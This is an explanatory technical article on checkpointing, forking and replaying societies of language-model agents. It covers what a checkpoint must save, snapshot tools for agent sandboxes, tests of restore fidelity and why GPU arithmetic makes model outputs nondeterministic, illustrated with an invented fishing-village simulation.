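# Checkpointing, forking and replaying societies of language-model agents

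## What do checkpointing, forking and replaying mean?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a running computer program, complete enough for the program to resume from it later. Engineers have long used checkpoints to avoid losing all of a long computation if it crashes near the end. In the last few years, researchers have also used them to study small simulated societies of language-model agents. They save the society at some moment and start several continuations, called forks, from the saved copy. A researcher may change one thing in a fork to see what effect it has, or change nothing to see how much the outcome varies from the same past. "Replaying" is the most ambiguous of the three terms, because researchers use it for at least four different operations.

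### Agents, tokens and steps

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Suppose the text so far reads "Tomorrow I will catch", and the model gives 50% to "four", 30% to "five" and 20% to "six". The software that runs the model draws one of these at random in those proportions, adds it to the text, and has the model compute the next set of probabilities. This deliberate draw is sampling randomness. A setting called temperature governs how much room it has. If *z*ᵢ is the model's raw score for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, then

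*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of "four" from 50% to about 66%. At a temperature of zero the software takes the top-scoring token, but in practice some randomness often remains.

An agent is a language model and the software around it. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system as one in which each agent has a role, instructions, a context and a set of tools, and the work proceeds through model calls, messages between agents and actions on an outside environment. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software has to save anything the agent needs to remember in a file and put it back into the prompt.

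*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known way of doing this, used in a simulated town called Smallville with twenty-five agents running on ChatGPT. Each agent has a memory stream, a time-stamped list in plain English of what it has seen and done. Before a decision, the program scores each entry for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation, adds the three scores, and copies the top entries into the prompt. Two or three times a simulated day, the model also condenses recent entries into more general conclusions. These conclusions and the agent's plans go into the same list. A remark from one random draw can therefore stay in the list for days and then be included in the prompt for a much later decision.

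A society of such agents advances in steps. In Smallville a server reads what each agent is doing, moves the agents, updates the objects they use (an idle coffee machine starts brewing), and writes into each agent's memory whatever lies within its range of view. Then the next step begins. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocioVerse2*, a recent platform for social simulation, reduce the cycle to two equations:

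*B*ₜ = *f*(*P*, *E*ₜ) and *E*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*E*ₜ, *B*ₜ).

Here *P* is the population, *E* the environment and *B* the behaviour. The function *f* is whatever produces behaviour, such as a language model with its prompts, and *g* updates the environment. The second equation causes trouble later because behaviour at one step, including any accident in it, becomes part of the environment at the next.

### A fishing village

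In an invented example, six language-model agents live off one fishery for 100 days. The fish stock is scored from 0 (an empty sea) to 100 (a full one). Each morning the simulation shows every agent the current stock, the agents talk, and each decides how much to catch. In the evening an ordinary program subtracts the six catches, lets the remaining fish breed, and makes a random draw for the weather. Agents can say whatever they like in conversation, but none of them can see what another has caught.

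At the end of day 80, the researcher saves a checkpoint. The researcher wants to know whether the stock would be higher on day 100 if the village kept a public record of catches, such as a board in the harbour listing what each agent took the day before.

The checkpoint is meant to hold the village's state, which is everything that affects what happens next: agents, sea, messages, clocks, random-number streams and the model itself. The history is the 80 days that led to that state. The live run is the original run, continued to day 100 without interruption. If the researcher starts again from the checkpoint and changes nothing, the new run is a control fork; if the researcher puts up the board, it is a treated fork.

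### Four operations that go by the name of "replay"

| Operation | Where days 1 to 80 come from | Where days 81 to 100 come from |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | The recording | The recording |
| Prefix re-execution | Recorded actions, applied to a fresh village | New model calls |
| Resuming from a checkpoint | The saved copy | New model calls |
| Rerunning from the start | New model calls | New model calls |

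Playback shows a recording of a past run, like a television replay. In *Generative Agents*, Park and colleagues had people watch what the paper calls a replay of one agent's life in the town, to judge how believable the agents were. A playback of the village shows the same catches every time, so it can't show what would happen if the village had a board.

Prefix re-execution rebuilds the day-80 state from the record. The researcher starts a fresh village, applies the 480 recorded catches (six a day for 80 days) in their original order, and lets the model take over on day 81. *ControlScope* (2026), a study of how agents revise their workflows, calls this "prefix replay". Its procedure uses an isolated workspace to repeat every interaction with the environment up to a chosen point, and compares the calls, their arguments, the responses and the final files with the original record.

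Luan and colleagues built a variant called SymTrace, which restarts the whole multi-agent program. Each time the program is about to call a model or a tool, SymTrace checks the request against the log and returns the logged answer. If the request doesn't match the log, the replay stops. From the chosen point on, the program makes real calls again. Replaying a call doesn't repeat its effects outside the program. For example, returning the logged answer "you caught four fish" doesn't remove any fish from the sea. Luan and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to cases where the researcher has reset, isolated or restored any outside state that matters.

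Resuming from a checkpoint loads the saved state without rerunning the steps that led to it. LangGraph, LangChain's widely used library for building agents, works this way. It saves a snapshot of the program's state at each "super-step", LangChain's term for one round of the program, and a user can go back to any snapshot. In LangChain's current documentation, "replay" means starting again from an earlier checkpoint. The program reuses the saved results of steps before the checkpoint and reruns every step after it, including all model calls and requests to outside services. LangChain warns that these calls and requests may return different results. "Fork" means editing the saved state before starting again. The edit creates a new checkpoint that branches off, leaving the original history unchanged.

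A LangGraph "replay" of the village from day 80 is thus a control fork, and a LangGraph "fork" with the board added is a treated one. Because a LangGraph replay executes the later steps again, it may not show what happened the first time. An older edition of LangChain's documentation used the word in the opposite sense, saying that LangGraph "re-played" a step it had already executed instead of executing it again.

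The placement of checkpoints also limits where a researcher can return to. By default, LangGraph treats a program nested inside another as a single step and saves one checkpoint for all of it. If the researcher had put each day's bargaining in a nested program, they could return to the start of day 80 but not to the middle of that day's bargaining.

Rerunning from the start is the crudest of the four. The researcher keeps the set-up but discards the history, and has the model generate all 100 days again. Luan and colleagues tested this on web tasks, not societies, by trying to reproduce the failures in 536 runs from three multi-agent frameworks. A full rerun reproduced the failure in 67.97% of attempts. SymTrace, which rebuilt the run up to a chosen point from the log and generated only the rest, reproduced it in 80.78%. Although the model ran at temperature zero throughout, about a fifth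 of the continuations from a rebuilt past did not end in the recorded failure.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) separates two standards for how closely a resumed run should agree with the original. Exact replay means that the continuation is identical to the reference run at every step, so the same six agents land the same catches on each day from 81 to 100. A distributional match is a weaker standard. It requires that, over many continuations, restored villages collapse as often as the live village would if its last twenty days could be run many times, but individual runs don't have to agree. Researchers need exact replay to explain one particular collapse, while a distributional match is enough to support a claim about how often villages collapse.

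Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed existing methods for intervening partway through an agent's run. Some re-execute a prefix, some edit a checkpoint, and at least one resumes from a recorded conversation, though there is no account of how it restores the rest of the state. They found no reported measurements of how often restored runs agree with a reference run, which they call a replay certificate.

### What forking saves, and what it is for

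The simplest reason to fork is to simulate fewer days. Ten forks of the village from day 80 share their first 80 days, so the researcher simulates 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 village-days instead of the 10 × 100 = 1,000 needed for ten full runs. In general, *n* forks from day *c* of a run that lasts *L* days require *c* + *n*(*L* − *c*) simulated days, against *nL* for full runs. The saving is much smaller when the checkpoint comes early. Ten forks from day 20 would require 20 + 10 × 80 = 820 days, a saving that is hardly worth the engineering.

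A village-day is a rough unit. If prompts grow longer as memories accumulate, the last twenty days use the most compute and the saving is smaller than 72%. The ten full runs also produce ten different histories, which the forks do not.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) likewise avoids repeated work when testing agents that talk to customers. Its method, DIVERT, saves the complete state of a conversation at selected turns and continues from there with a different message from the simulated user, so the earlier turns don't have to run again. In one example, a user wants to cancel a reservation but has no proof of insurance. In the original conversation, the agent follows the policy and escalates the case without cancelling. In the branch, the simulated user supplies an insurance confirmation number, and the agent wrongly cancels the reservation even though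 the system's own record shows no insurance.

That example is a test of an intervention, and the harbour board would be another. The second use of forks is to resample chance. Suppose the researcher runs ten control forks and the stock on day 100 comes out between 35 and 41 in all of them. Then chance after the day-80 checkpoint probably had little effect on the outcome. If the forks instead end anywhere between 5 and 70, chance could still have changed the outcome greatly in the last twenty days, and any explanation of why the live village ended at 12 needs to allow for that. Tests of interventions depend on this resampling, because a treated fork that ends ten points above the live run suggests an effect if the control forks end close together, but means very little if they are widely spread.

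### From Smallville to "Inject, Fork, Compare"

Forking has been part of these simulations almost from the beginning. The code that Park and colleagues published in 2023 starts each run as a "fork" of a saved one, so even a first run needs a saved town to start from.

For its main comparison, *Generative Agents* used a saved moment differently. It compared the full agent design with versions that lacked some kinds of memory. If each version had spent its own two days in Smallville, the towns would have ended up in different states and been hard to compare. So the researchers ran the town once with the full design, stopped after two simulated days, and put the same interview questions to the same agents with parts of their memory switched off. The paper acknowledges that the agents with less memory answered from a life they would not have led, so the measured differences are probably too small.

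A Smallville user could intervene during a run by setting Isabella's stove to "burning" while she made breakfast, and the agent would turn it off and start again. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write, in 2026, that nobody could intervene in a run on this first wave of platforms once it had started. However, the Smallville demonstration had no untouched copy of the same morning to compare with the altered one.

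Lee, Di Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Inject, Fork, Compare*, made that second copy the centre of their system. They complained that simulation platforms ran along a single path, so that every new hypothesis meant another run from start to finish, and they proposed three operations as a remedy:

- **Inject** puts an outside event into the simulation at any moment, including a past one.
- **Fork** captures the state at a chosen time, including market positions, social posts and pending transactions, and clones it into an independent branch.
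- **Compare** shows two branches side by side, with prices, posts and trades on a timeline and the agents' stated reasons for each trade.

Their demonstration is a toy commodity market with fourteen GPT-4o-mini agents, which trade according to assigned strategies and discuss the news on a social feed. Starting from a stable market, the user injects a major oil pipeline explosion in the Middle East into one branch and a surprise increase in OPEC production into the other, then watches the two markets diverge.

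The agents in both branches go on sampling tokens after the fork, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to state that forking in this way ensures that differences between branches "stem solely from the diverging events". Two branches with the same pipeline explosion would also drift apart, and the demonstration includes no such pair to show by how much. It makes the idea very clear as a demonstration of an interface, but it doesn't measure what either event did to the market.

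Systems from 2026 can branch simulations with far more than fourteen agents. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates the evacuation of a university commencement with 12,278 agents, and is fast enough for live use because it calls the model only for agents whose situation has changed. Five emergency-preparedness professionals used it to move exits, reword announcements and compare the branches. Zhang and colleagues' platform makes the branch part of the formal definition of a study. An intervention enters the environment at a chosen step, and its effects spread through the same two equations as everything else.

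## What must a checkpoint save?

A checkpoint must save everything that affects what happens next, except what the program can recompute from the other saved data. For the fishing village at the end of day 80, that means saving more than the six agents and the sea.

| Part of the state | In the village | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personas and instructions | The text that tells the model who each fisher is and what they want | A cautious fisher resumes as a generic one |
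| Memories and conversation histories | Eighty days of promises, quarrels and plans | An agent breaks a promise from day 79 because its prompt no longer mentions it |
| Environment | The fish stock and anything else in the harbour | The sea is full again on day 81 |
| Undelivered messages | A warning that one agent wrote on the evening of day 80 for the next morning | The warning never arrives, and its author waits for a reply |
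| Turn order | Whose turn it is to speak first on day 81 | A different agent makes the opening proposal, and the others respond to that one |
| Clocks | The day number and the time stamps on memories | The program treats old memories as new, or new ones as old |
| Positions of random-number streams | The point that the weather generator has reached | Day 81 gets the wrong weather |
| Files and running processes | A ledger that an agent keeps in a file, and a script that updates it | The agent consults a ledger that is missing or out of date |
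| Outside services | An online market where the agents sell their fish | The market has already sold fish that the restored agents have yet to catch |
| Code and model version | The evening program, the prompt templates and the model | A new breeding rule or a new model passes for an effect of the harbour board |

A checkpoint must also save the simulation's current time, which is easy to overlook. A program that ranks memories by recency, as Smallville's did, compares each memory's time stamp with the current time. If the restored village starts again from day 0, every memory is dated in the future, and the ranking that decides what goes into each prompt stops making sense. If the program uses the computer's real clock instead, restoring the village three weeks later leaves a three-week gap in the agents' lives.

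Random-number streams are the other part that people tend to forget. A computer's "random" numbers usually come from a formula that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long fixed sequence, which the program uses in order. A checkpoint must therefore save how far along the sequence the run had got, as well as the seed.

A researcher can leave out anything that can be recomputed from the rest of the checkpoint. The main example is the attention cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the same prompt twice. The software can rebuild this cache from the prompt, though not always with exactly the same numerical values. The model itself belongs in the checkpoint. If the model is open, the researcher can save its weights, but if it is hosted, they can only record its name and settings and can't save whatever else the provider holds on its servers.

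### What WhatIf stores after each round

Li and colleagues designed WhatIf, the evacuation simulation, to write two records to a database after set-up and after every completed round. The snapshot record holds each agent's position, status and latest decision, the messages within each group, and any changes to the surroundings, such as threats, obstacles and extra exits. The runtime record holds what the agents need to carry on: their prompt histories, current destinations and exposure counters, and the tables that track where each group is heading.

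To restore a run, the program recreates the initial agents and then overwrites them with the saved values. A fork gets its own database entry, with a pointer to its parent and a copy of the parent's records up to the chosen round. If the runtime record for that round is missing, the program can still restore the agents' positions, but not their conversations or destinations. This partial state is enough for playback but is a poor starting point for an experiment.

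WhatIf has less to save than Smallville would, because its agents carry only a short recent history and no long-term memory stream. But the published list of saved items doesn't include the position of any random-number stream, and the simulation uses random draws to place lightning strikes, for example, and to give an agent a 50% chance of reacting to a nearby coordinator. Unless the program stores the position somewhere else, two forks from the same round could have different lightning even if every agent made the same decisions. This probably matters little to emergency planners who are exploring ideas, but it would matter a lot to someone who wanted to attribute a drop in casualties to moving an exit.

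### Copying files and running programs

The village could run as one ordinary program, and its whole state might fit in a single file. Saving the state is harder when each agent has its own computer, where it edits files, installs software and leaves programs running. Engineers usually put such an agent in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that behaves like a full computer. LangGraph's checkpoints hold only the logical state of the agent program, so restoring one does not undo commands the agent has already run in its sandbox.

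In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage an incomplete restore does. They used 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that an agent does by typing commands, and included only tasks that their agent had solved in a clean run. They interrupted each run once, at a random point, and then restored either the chat history alone or the chat history and the files. They did not restore the programs that had been running in either case.

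When the rest of the run followed the original recording, 6% of tasks succeeded with only the chat history restored, and 48% succeeded with the files restored as well. When a live model made the remaining decisions, 28% and 34% succeeded, respectively. Restarting from the beginning solved every task, but the median task took 1.81 times as long with the recording and 1.55 times as long with the live model.

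The live model did better than the recording after a chat-only restore because an agent can sometimes repair a broken environment. This helps someone who just wants the job done, but it is a nuisance in an experiment, because an agent that spends day 81 rebuilding a lost ledger is doing work its counterpart in the live run never had to do. The repair can also make the fault harder to find, since the run still finishes.

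A checkpoint that saves both files and running programs can still be incomplete if it leaves out the terminal session. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found this while building StateFork, a common set of commands for saving and restoring an agent's environment with different underlying tools. A command-line program can't resume properly unless the terminal it was attached to is also restored, and the group had underestimated how much this mattered. DAPLab's own tool, Waypoint, saves the terminal session too. Saving a container as a new image preserves less. It keeps edited files and installed packages but loses running services, background jobs, network connections and the state of the command line, such as the current folder and any variables the agent has set.

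DAPLab ran the same search method on Terminal-Bench with several of these tools. As a baseline, it ran an agent 20 times from a clean start and kept the best attempt. This baseline solved under 30% of tasks after more than two hours. With Waypoint, the search matched that rate in under ten minutes and then exceeded it. A tool that saved only files did about as well as the baseline, and one that saved files and process memory but not the terminal did worse. DAPLab blames the worse result on both slow checkpoints and the missing terminal, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The comparison also doesn't include the time for a single save or restore.

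Such timings are available for two other systems. Both use copy-on-write, in which a fork and its original share stored data and the system copies a piece of it only when one of them changes that piece. *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a fork that captures an agent's files, processes and connections to its tools in one step. It took 134 to 143 milliseconds whether the container was 42 megabytes or 5.8 gigabytes, and returning to an earlier state took 140 to 147 milliseconds. On the same images, Docker's standard command for saving a container took 658 to 725 milliseconds, and a full copy of the largest image took 53 seconds.

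*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) goes further by saving only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. On its coding tasks, one step changed an average of 12.2% of the agent's process memory and about 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty one on top to hold new changes. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the process and can quickly start new ones from it. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds on average and restoring took 1.86, or 9.29 if the system had discarded the frozen process and had to use a stored image. Two existing sandbox systems, E2B and CubeSandbox, took 425 and 644 milliseconds to restore on the same workload.

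The Shepherd and DeltaBox figures come from different machines and tasks, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking the two systems. Their speed matters most for searches and training runs that constantly return to earlier states. A researcher who saves the village once a day, between rounds of model calls that take seconds each, could use a much slower tool as long as it saved everything.

None of these tools can save a service on someone else's computer. Yu and colleagues sort an agent's actions by whether they can be undone. File changes are reversible. Database writes are "compensable", meaning the user can supply a program to undo them. Emails and model calls are irreversible, and Shepherd can only record that they happened. DeltaBox also restores nothing outside the sandbox. If the village sells its catch on a real online market, ten forks will sell the same fish ten times. The researcher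 would do better to simulate a small market and save its state along with the sea's.

### Snapshot or prefix re-execution?

A researcher who has the record of days 1 to 80 can rebuild the state at day 80 by prefix re-execution, so they don't strictly need a snapshot, which is a direct copy of the state.

The obvious drawback of this method is that restoring a state is slow. When Dong and colleagues tested a version of it on their coding tasks, a restore took 14.2 seconds on average. About 51% of that time went to repeating earlier actions, 45% to restarting the agent and reloading its indexes, and 4% to copying files. Longer histories take longer to restore. DeltaBox has an optional mode that combines the methods. It skips the snapshot after an action that only reads files, and repeats that action if someone later returns to that point. Such actions accounted for 77% of checkpoints in one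 of its tests, so skipping them saves a lot of memory.

Re-executing the village's 80 evenings would take almost no time, because the evening program does only a little arithmetic. The researcher can rebuild the sea from the 480 recorded catches, but rebuilding the agents also requires every recorded model response, including the conversations and any conclusions that the program wrote into the agents' memories.

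Reliability matters more when choosing between a snapshot and re-execution. A snapshot leaves out whatever its designer forgot. Re-execution recreates many of the forgotten parts because the fresh village goes through the same steps and uses up the same weather draws, but it works only if those steps have the same effects the second time.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss a case where nobody checked this. TRACE, a data set by Min and colleagues, compares how agents continue a task after a program has shortened their history. Min and colleagues rebuilt the starting state at 590 points by re-executing recorded code, because the environment's own save and load functions didn't restore part of the server's state. They compared hashes, short fingerprints that change with almost any change in the underlying data, to confirm that both sides of each comparison started from the same state. But they computed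 the hashes from the instructions for rebuilding the state, so the hashes can't reveal differences in the state those instructions produced. If the village's weather had no fixed seed, replaying the same 480 catches could produce two different seas with identical hashes.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such differences in small tests of the same environment, so TRACE's states may well have matched. But they ran five short scripts of their own and none of TRACE's 590 histories.

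### Why to save between turns

All parts of a snapshot have to come from the same moment. Suppose the researcher copies the village in the evening, when the program has subtracted only three of the six catches from the sea. If the restored program starts the evening again, it subtracts those three catches twice. If it goes straight to the next morning, it never subtracts the other three, and those fish are counted both as caught and as still in the sea.

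A checkpoint taken between turns has no half-finished actions to save. DeltaBox waits until the agent has completed an action and no file is half-written, then copies memory and files while the agent waits for the model's next response. Saving takes less time than the model's response, so the checkpoint caused no measurable delay for the agent. DeltaBox lets the agent continue only after restoring both its memory and its files, because otherwise the agent could act on its memory of a file that no longer exists.

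Wu and colleagues also save at turn boundaries, and they found that more than 75% of turns changed nothing that a later restore would need. Their system therefore checks what each turn changed in the sandbox, then saves files, processes, both or neither. It doesn't rely on the command itself, because a command that runs a script may change a thousand files or none.

One agent may have paused while another is still acting, so the researcher has to wait until all six agents have finished before saving. They also have to make sure that every message is either in its recipient's history or in a saved queue. WhatIf does this by saving after complete rounds. It also locks the simulation while someone forks it or intervenes, so that a second user can't change the state meanwhile. A researcher who wants to alter one remark halfway through the morning's talk needs to treat each remark as a turn and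 save after it.

### Five copies that agree and are all wrong

Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that a faulty snapshot can pass a test that restores it several times and checks whether the copies match. They wrote their own snapshot tool for AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to fill hidden slots in a grid. They chose 24 states across six subject areas, with either 5 or 21 hidden slots, one-third and two-thirds of the way through a task.

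A fixed program that already had the correct answers made each tool call in place of a model and retried any that failed, so sampling randomness could not cause any differences.

The researchers first tested the snapshots with random tool failures switched off. For every state tested, five restored copies had identical hashes. When the researchers changed single fields in the snapshots, the hash detected all 45 changes. They then made each tool call fail at random, with a probability of 0.05 or 0.20. Each of the 24 states had its own seed, and every restored copy of a state started from that state's seed.

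| Comparison | States that differed, failure rate 0.05 | States that differed, failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Prefix re-execution against the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Five restored copies against one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy against the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the stream's position saved, against the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
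| Final score, in any comparison | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshot had left out the position of the random-number stream. The live run had used part of the stream by the time of the checkpoint, while the restored copies all started again from the beginning. The copies therefore matched one another but not the live run.

The same thing could happen in the village. After 80 days the weather generator has drawn 80 numbers, and the live run draws the 81st for its next evening. Ten control forks that restart the generator from the original seed would all draw the first number instead. Every fork would repeat day 1's weather on day 81, and the researcher would see their weather match perfectly.

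Researchers add seeds to make their runs reproducible, but here the seed also made the error reproducible, so the fault was harder to see. In a separate experiment without seeds, the five copies disagreed with one another in 17 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 22 at the higher one, so comparing the copies would have revealed the fault.

It is also worth asking why the restored copies matched the live run in any states at all. If *p* is the failure rate, two unrelated streams give the same result on one tool call with probability

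(1 − *p*)² + *p*²,

which is 0.905 for a rate of 0.05 and 0.68 for 0.20. The continuations averaged only seven or eight calls, so some matched by luck, especially at the lower rate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that unrelated streams would produce differences in about 45% and 84% of states. The measured shares were 38% and 83%, so restoring the seed without the position was little better than using an unrelated stream.

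The program retried its calls until they succeeded, so the final score did not show the problem. A researcher studying the village might miss a fault in the same way by recording only whether any fish were left on day 100.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp added the version of the experiment with one seed per state after seeing results with the benchmark's single fixed seed, where restored copies differed from the live run in 18 and 24 states. They disclose this, and it doesn't weaken the explanation, because saving the position removed every difference. But they constructed the 24 states to cover certain combinations, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often snapshots fail elsewhere. The experiment also involved no model, so it can't show how much a fault like this changes the behaviour of model-driven agents. I expect a wrong storm would matter in the village, because its effect on the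 stock goes into six prompts the next morning, but nobody has measured this.

Saving the position may not be enough if several agents run in parallel and draw from one shared stream, because the number each agent gets depends on the order in which they draw. AgentCE-Bench's own software runs tasks in parallel this way, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp avoided the problem by running the tasks one at a time.

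### A restore that did nothing

Their other example comes from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps in which agents carry out tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved its databases as files and later copied the files back. The restore had no effect because the running program kept using a version of the databases it held in memory, and the program reported no error.

They found the fault only because their test compared a hash of the restored state with a hash of the saved one. When they cleared the databases from memory before each restore, all 25 restored copies across five tasks matched. The fault lay in their file-copying method, and they didn't test AppWorld's own save and load functions, so it is little evidence about AppWorld itself.

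In the village, this would be like loading a file with a stock of 40 into a program that still has a stock of 12 in memory. The agents would see 12 the next morning. WhatIf has the same risk because it keeps its maps and lists of exits in shared memory, so it explicitly resets them whenever it loads or switches a run. A simpler precaution is to restore each fork into a newly started program, then read the stock from inside that program and check it against the checkpoint.

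### How to test a checkpoint

The two faults need different checks. Comparing the restored state with the saved one would catch the AppWorld error, but it can't detect what the snapshot left out. To detect that, the researcher needs to compare the restored run with one that never went through the snapshot. The live run is best for this, but a run rebuilt by prefix re-execution in a fresh program also works.

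For the village, the test could go like this:

1. Replace the model with a fixed rule, such as "catch 2% of the visible stock and send one message to a neighbour". Any difference must now come from the checkpoint or the program around it.
2. Run the village to day 80, save a checkpoint, and let the live run continue to day 100.
3. Restore the checkpoint in a newly started program, change nothing, and run it to day 100 with the same rule.
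4. Compare every catch, message, weather draw and stock level, day by day.
5. Repeat this from other days and in other villages, and report how often the restored run matched the live one.

The result is a replay certificate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to decide in advance what rate is good enough, and to count attempts where the restore failed altogether. In an experiment they have designed but not yet run, they would accept a state only if five restored copies agree with one another and an unchanged restored run matches a separately executed reference.

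A certificate covers only what the test exercises. If the fixed rule never sends a message, a checkpoint that loses undelivered messages will pass. The researcher can check for such gaps by removing one part of the state at a time, such as the message queue or the weather generator's position, and confirming that the test fails each time.

Once the model is back, individual runs will usually differ even if the checkpoint is perfect, so the researcher has to check whether their outcomes match in distribution. One way is to make nine control forks from a checkpoint and rank their final fish stocks with that of the live run. If the restore is faithful, the live run is a tenth draw from the same distribution and, ignoring ties, has a one-in-ten chance of having the lowest stock. Across 40 independent villages, this should happen about four times. If it happens in 20, the restored villages are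 doing better than the ones they are supposed to continue, and the researcher should find out what the checkpoint is missing before putting up any harbour board.

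## Why do continuations from one checkpoint differ?

Even if the village's checkpoint is complete and the researcher runs the model on their own machine, where nobody else can change it, ten control forks from day 80 will usually diverge from one another. Most of the difference comes from sampling randomness, which the researcher can control or switch off. The rest comes from numerical nondeterminism. The same model, with the same input and settings, can compute slightly different probabilities when the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order.

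### What a seed fixes

After "Tomorrow I will catch", the model in the earlier example gave 50% to "four", 30% to "five" and 20% to "six". To choose, the software can take a random number between 0 and 1 and pick "four" if the number is below 0.5, "five" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "six" otherwise. Two forks that draw separately pick the same word with probability

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38,

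so they are more likely to disagree than to agree at this word alone. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of agreement only to about 50%.

Two forks with the same seed can still differ if the agents share one stream of random numbers and call the model in a different order in each fork. Suppose the next two numbers in the village's stream are 0.31 and 0.74, and two of the fishers, Ines and Tomas, call the model at almost the same time. If Ines's call arrives first, she writes "four" and Tomas writes "five", but if his arrives first, he writes "four" and she writes "five". With a shared stream, a message one token longer than before also uses one more number, which shifts every later draw in the village.

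The researcher can avoid both problems by giving each call its own random-number stream, with a seed computed from the day, the agent and the call number. The order in which calls arrive then has no effect on the draws.

A seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. If the random number is 0.5002 and the boundary between "four" and "five" moves from 0.5000 to 0.5004, the same number picks a different word. Temperature zero involves no random draw, but the top-scoring token can still change, which is one reason Luan and colleagues could not reproduce every failure at that setting.

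### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round off the rest. On a machine that keeps three significant digits,

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000, but

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010.

In the first sum, 1004 rounds to 1000 after each addition, so both fours are lost. In the second, the fours add up to 8 before being added to 1000, and 1008 rounds to 1010.

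The same thing happens in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that bfloat16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078, but adding them to 1 one at a time leaves it at 1. The 32-bit format FP32 has much finer steps and in this example gives the same result in both orders.

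A language model computes its token scores from a very large number of such sums across many layers, so tiny differences can arise in many places and spread.

### Batches and hardware

Yuan and colleagues think the order of additions changes from run to run because a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, uses many parallel threads that may finish in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes that explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The order in which threads finish rarely affects the order of additions in the operations a model uses to generate text.

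Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences to batch size instead. A server saves time by processing several requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one sum among several of them. A sum of 100 numbers might become five sums of 20, whose subtotals are then added. Grouping the additions differently changes the rounding. Each method gives the same answer every time it runs, but the server's load determines which one runs.

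I find this account more convincing for a single GPU, because it explains why repeating the multiplication always gave the same result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) likewise names varying batch sizes as the largest cause, and gives the example of a user's prompt sharing a batch with other people's requests. The village has no outside users, but its own calls can also change the batch size. An agent's call might share a batch with five others when the village runs alone, and with as many as 59 others when ten forks run at once.

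Changing the hardware affects the output more than changing the batch does. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on four benchmarks with three types of GPU, always at temperature zero. Each type of GPU may use a different routine for the same multiplication. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. On a single GPU, with only the make-up of the batches varying, 0% to 25% of the paired answers differed.

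The standard prompt for Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models tested, includes the current date, so runs that continued past midnight had different inputs. This alone changed the answers to up to 37.6% of prompts in a comparison that otherwise showed no differences. A researcher whose forks differ should therefore compare the exact prompts before attributing the difference to arithmetic.

### When two tokens are nearly tied

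A rounding error usually doesn't change the output, because the most likely token is far ahead of the second most likely. Yuan and colleagues show a pair of runs in which the two were close. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so software that always picks the most likely token wrote a different word.

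Cooper and colleagues compared the scores of the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions. The scores were within 0.1 of each other at about 1% of positions, which means that at temperature 1 the top token was at most about 10% more likely than the second. They were within 0.001 at roughly one position in 10,000. Moving from one type of GPU to another in bfloat16 typically changed the gap by 0.063, which is enough to reverse the order of many of the closest pairs.

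Yuan and colleagues tested how much such reversals change whole answers. They ran four models on five mathematics and programming benchmarks at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the text differed between at least two set-ups for over 90% of the problems with bfloat16, but for only 2.2% with FP32.

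The model's score varied much less than its text. Across the twelve set-ups, the standard deviation of its accuracy in bfloat16 was only about 1 percentage point on MATH500. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, it was about 9 points, or nearly three problems. Differently worded answers can lead to the same outcome, but outcomes can still vary a lot when the test is small and the answers are long.

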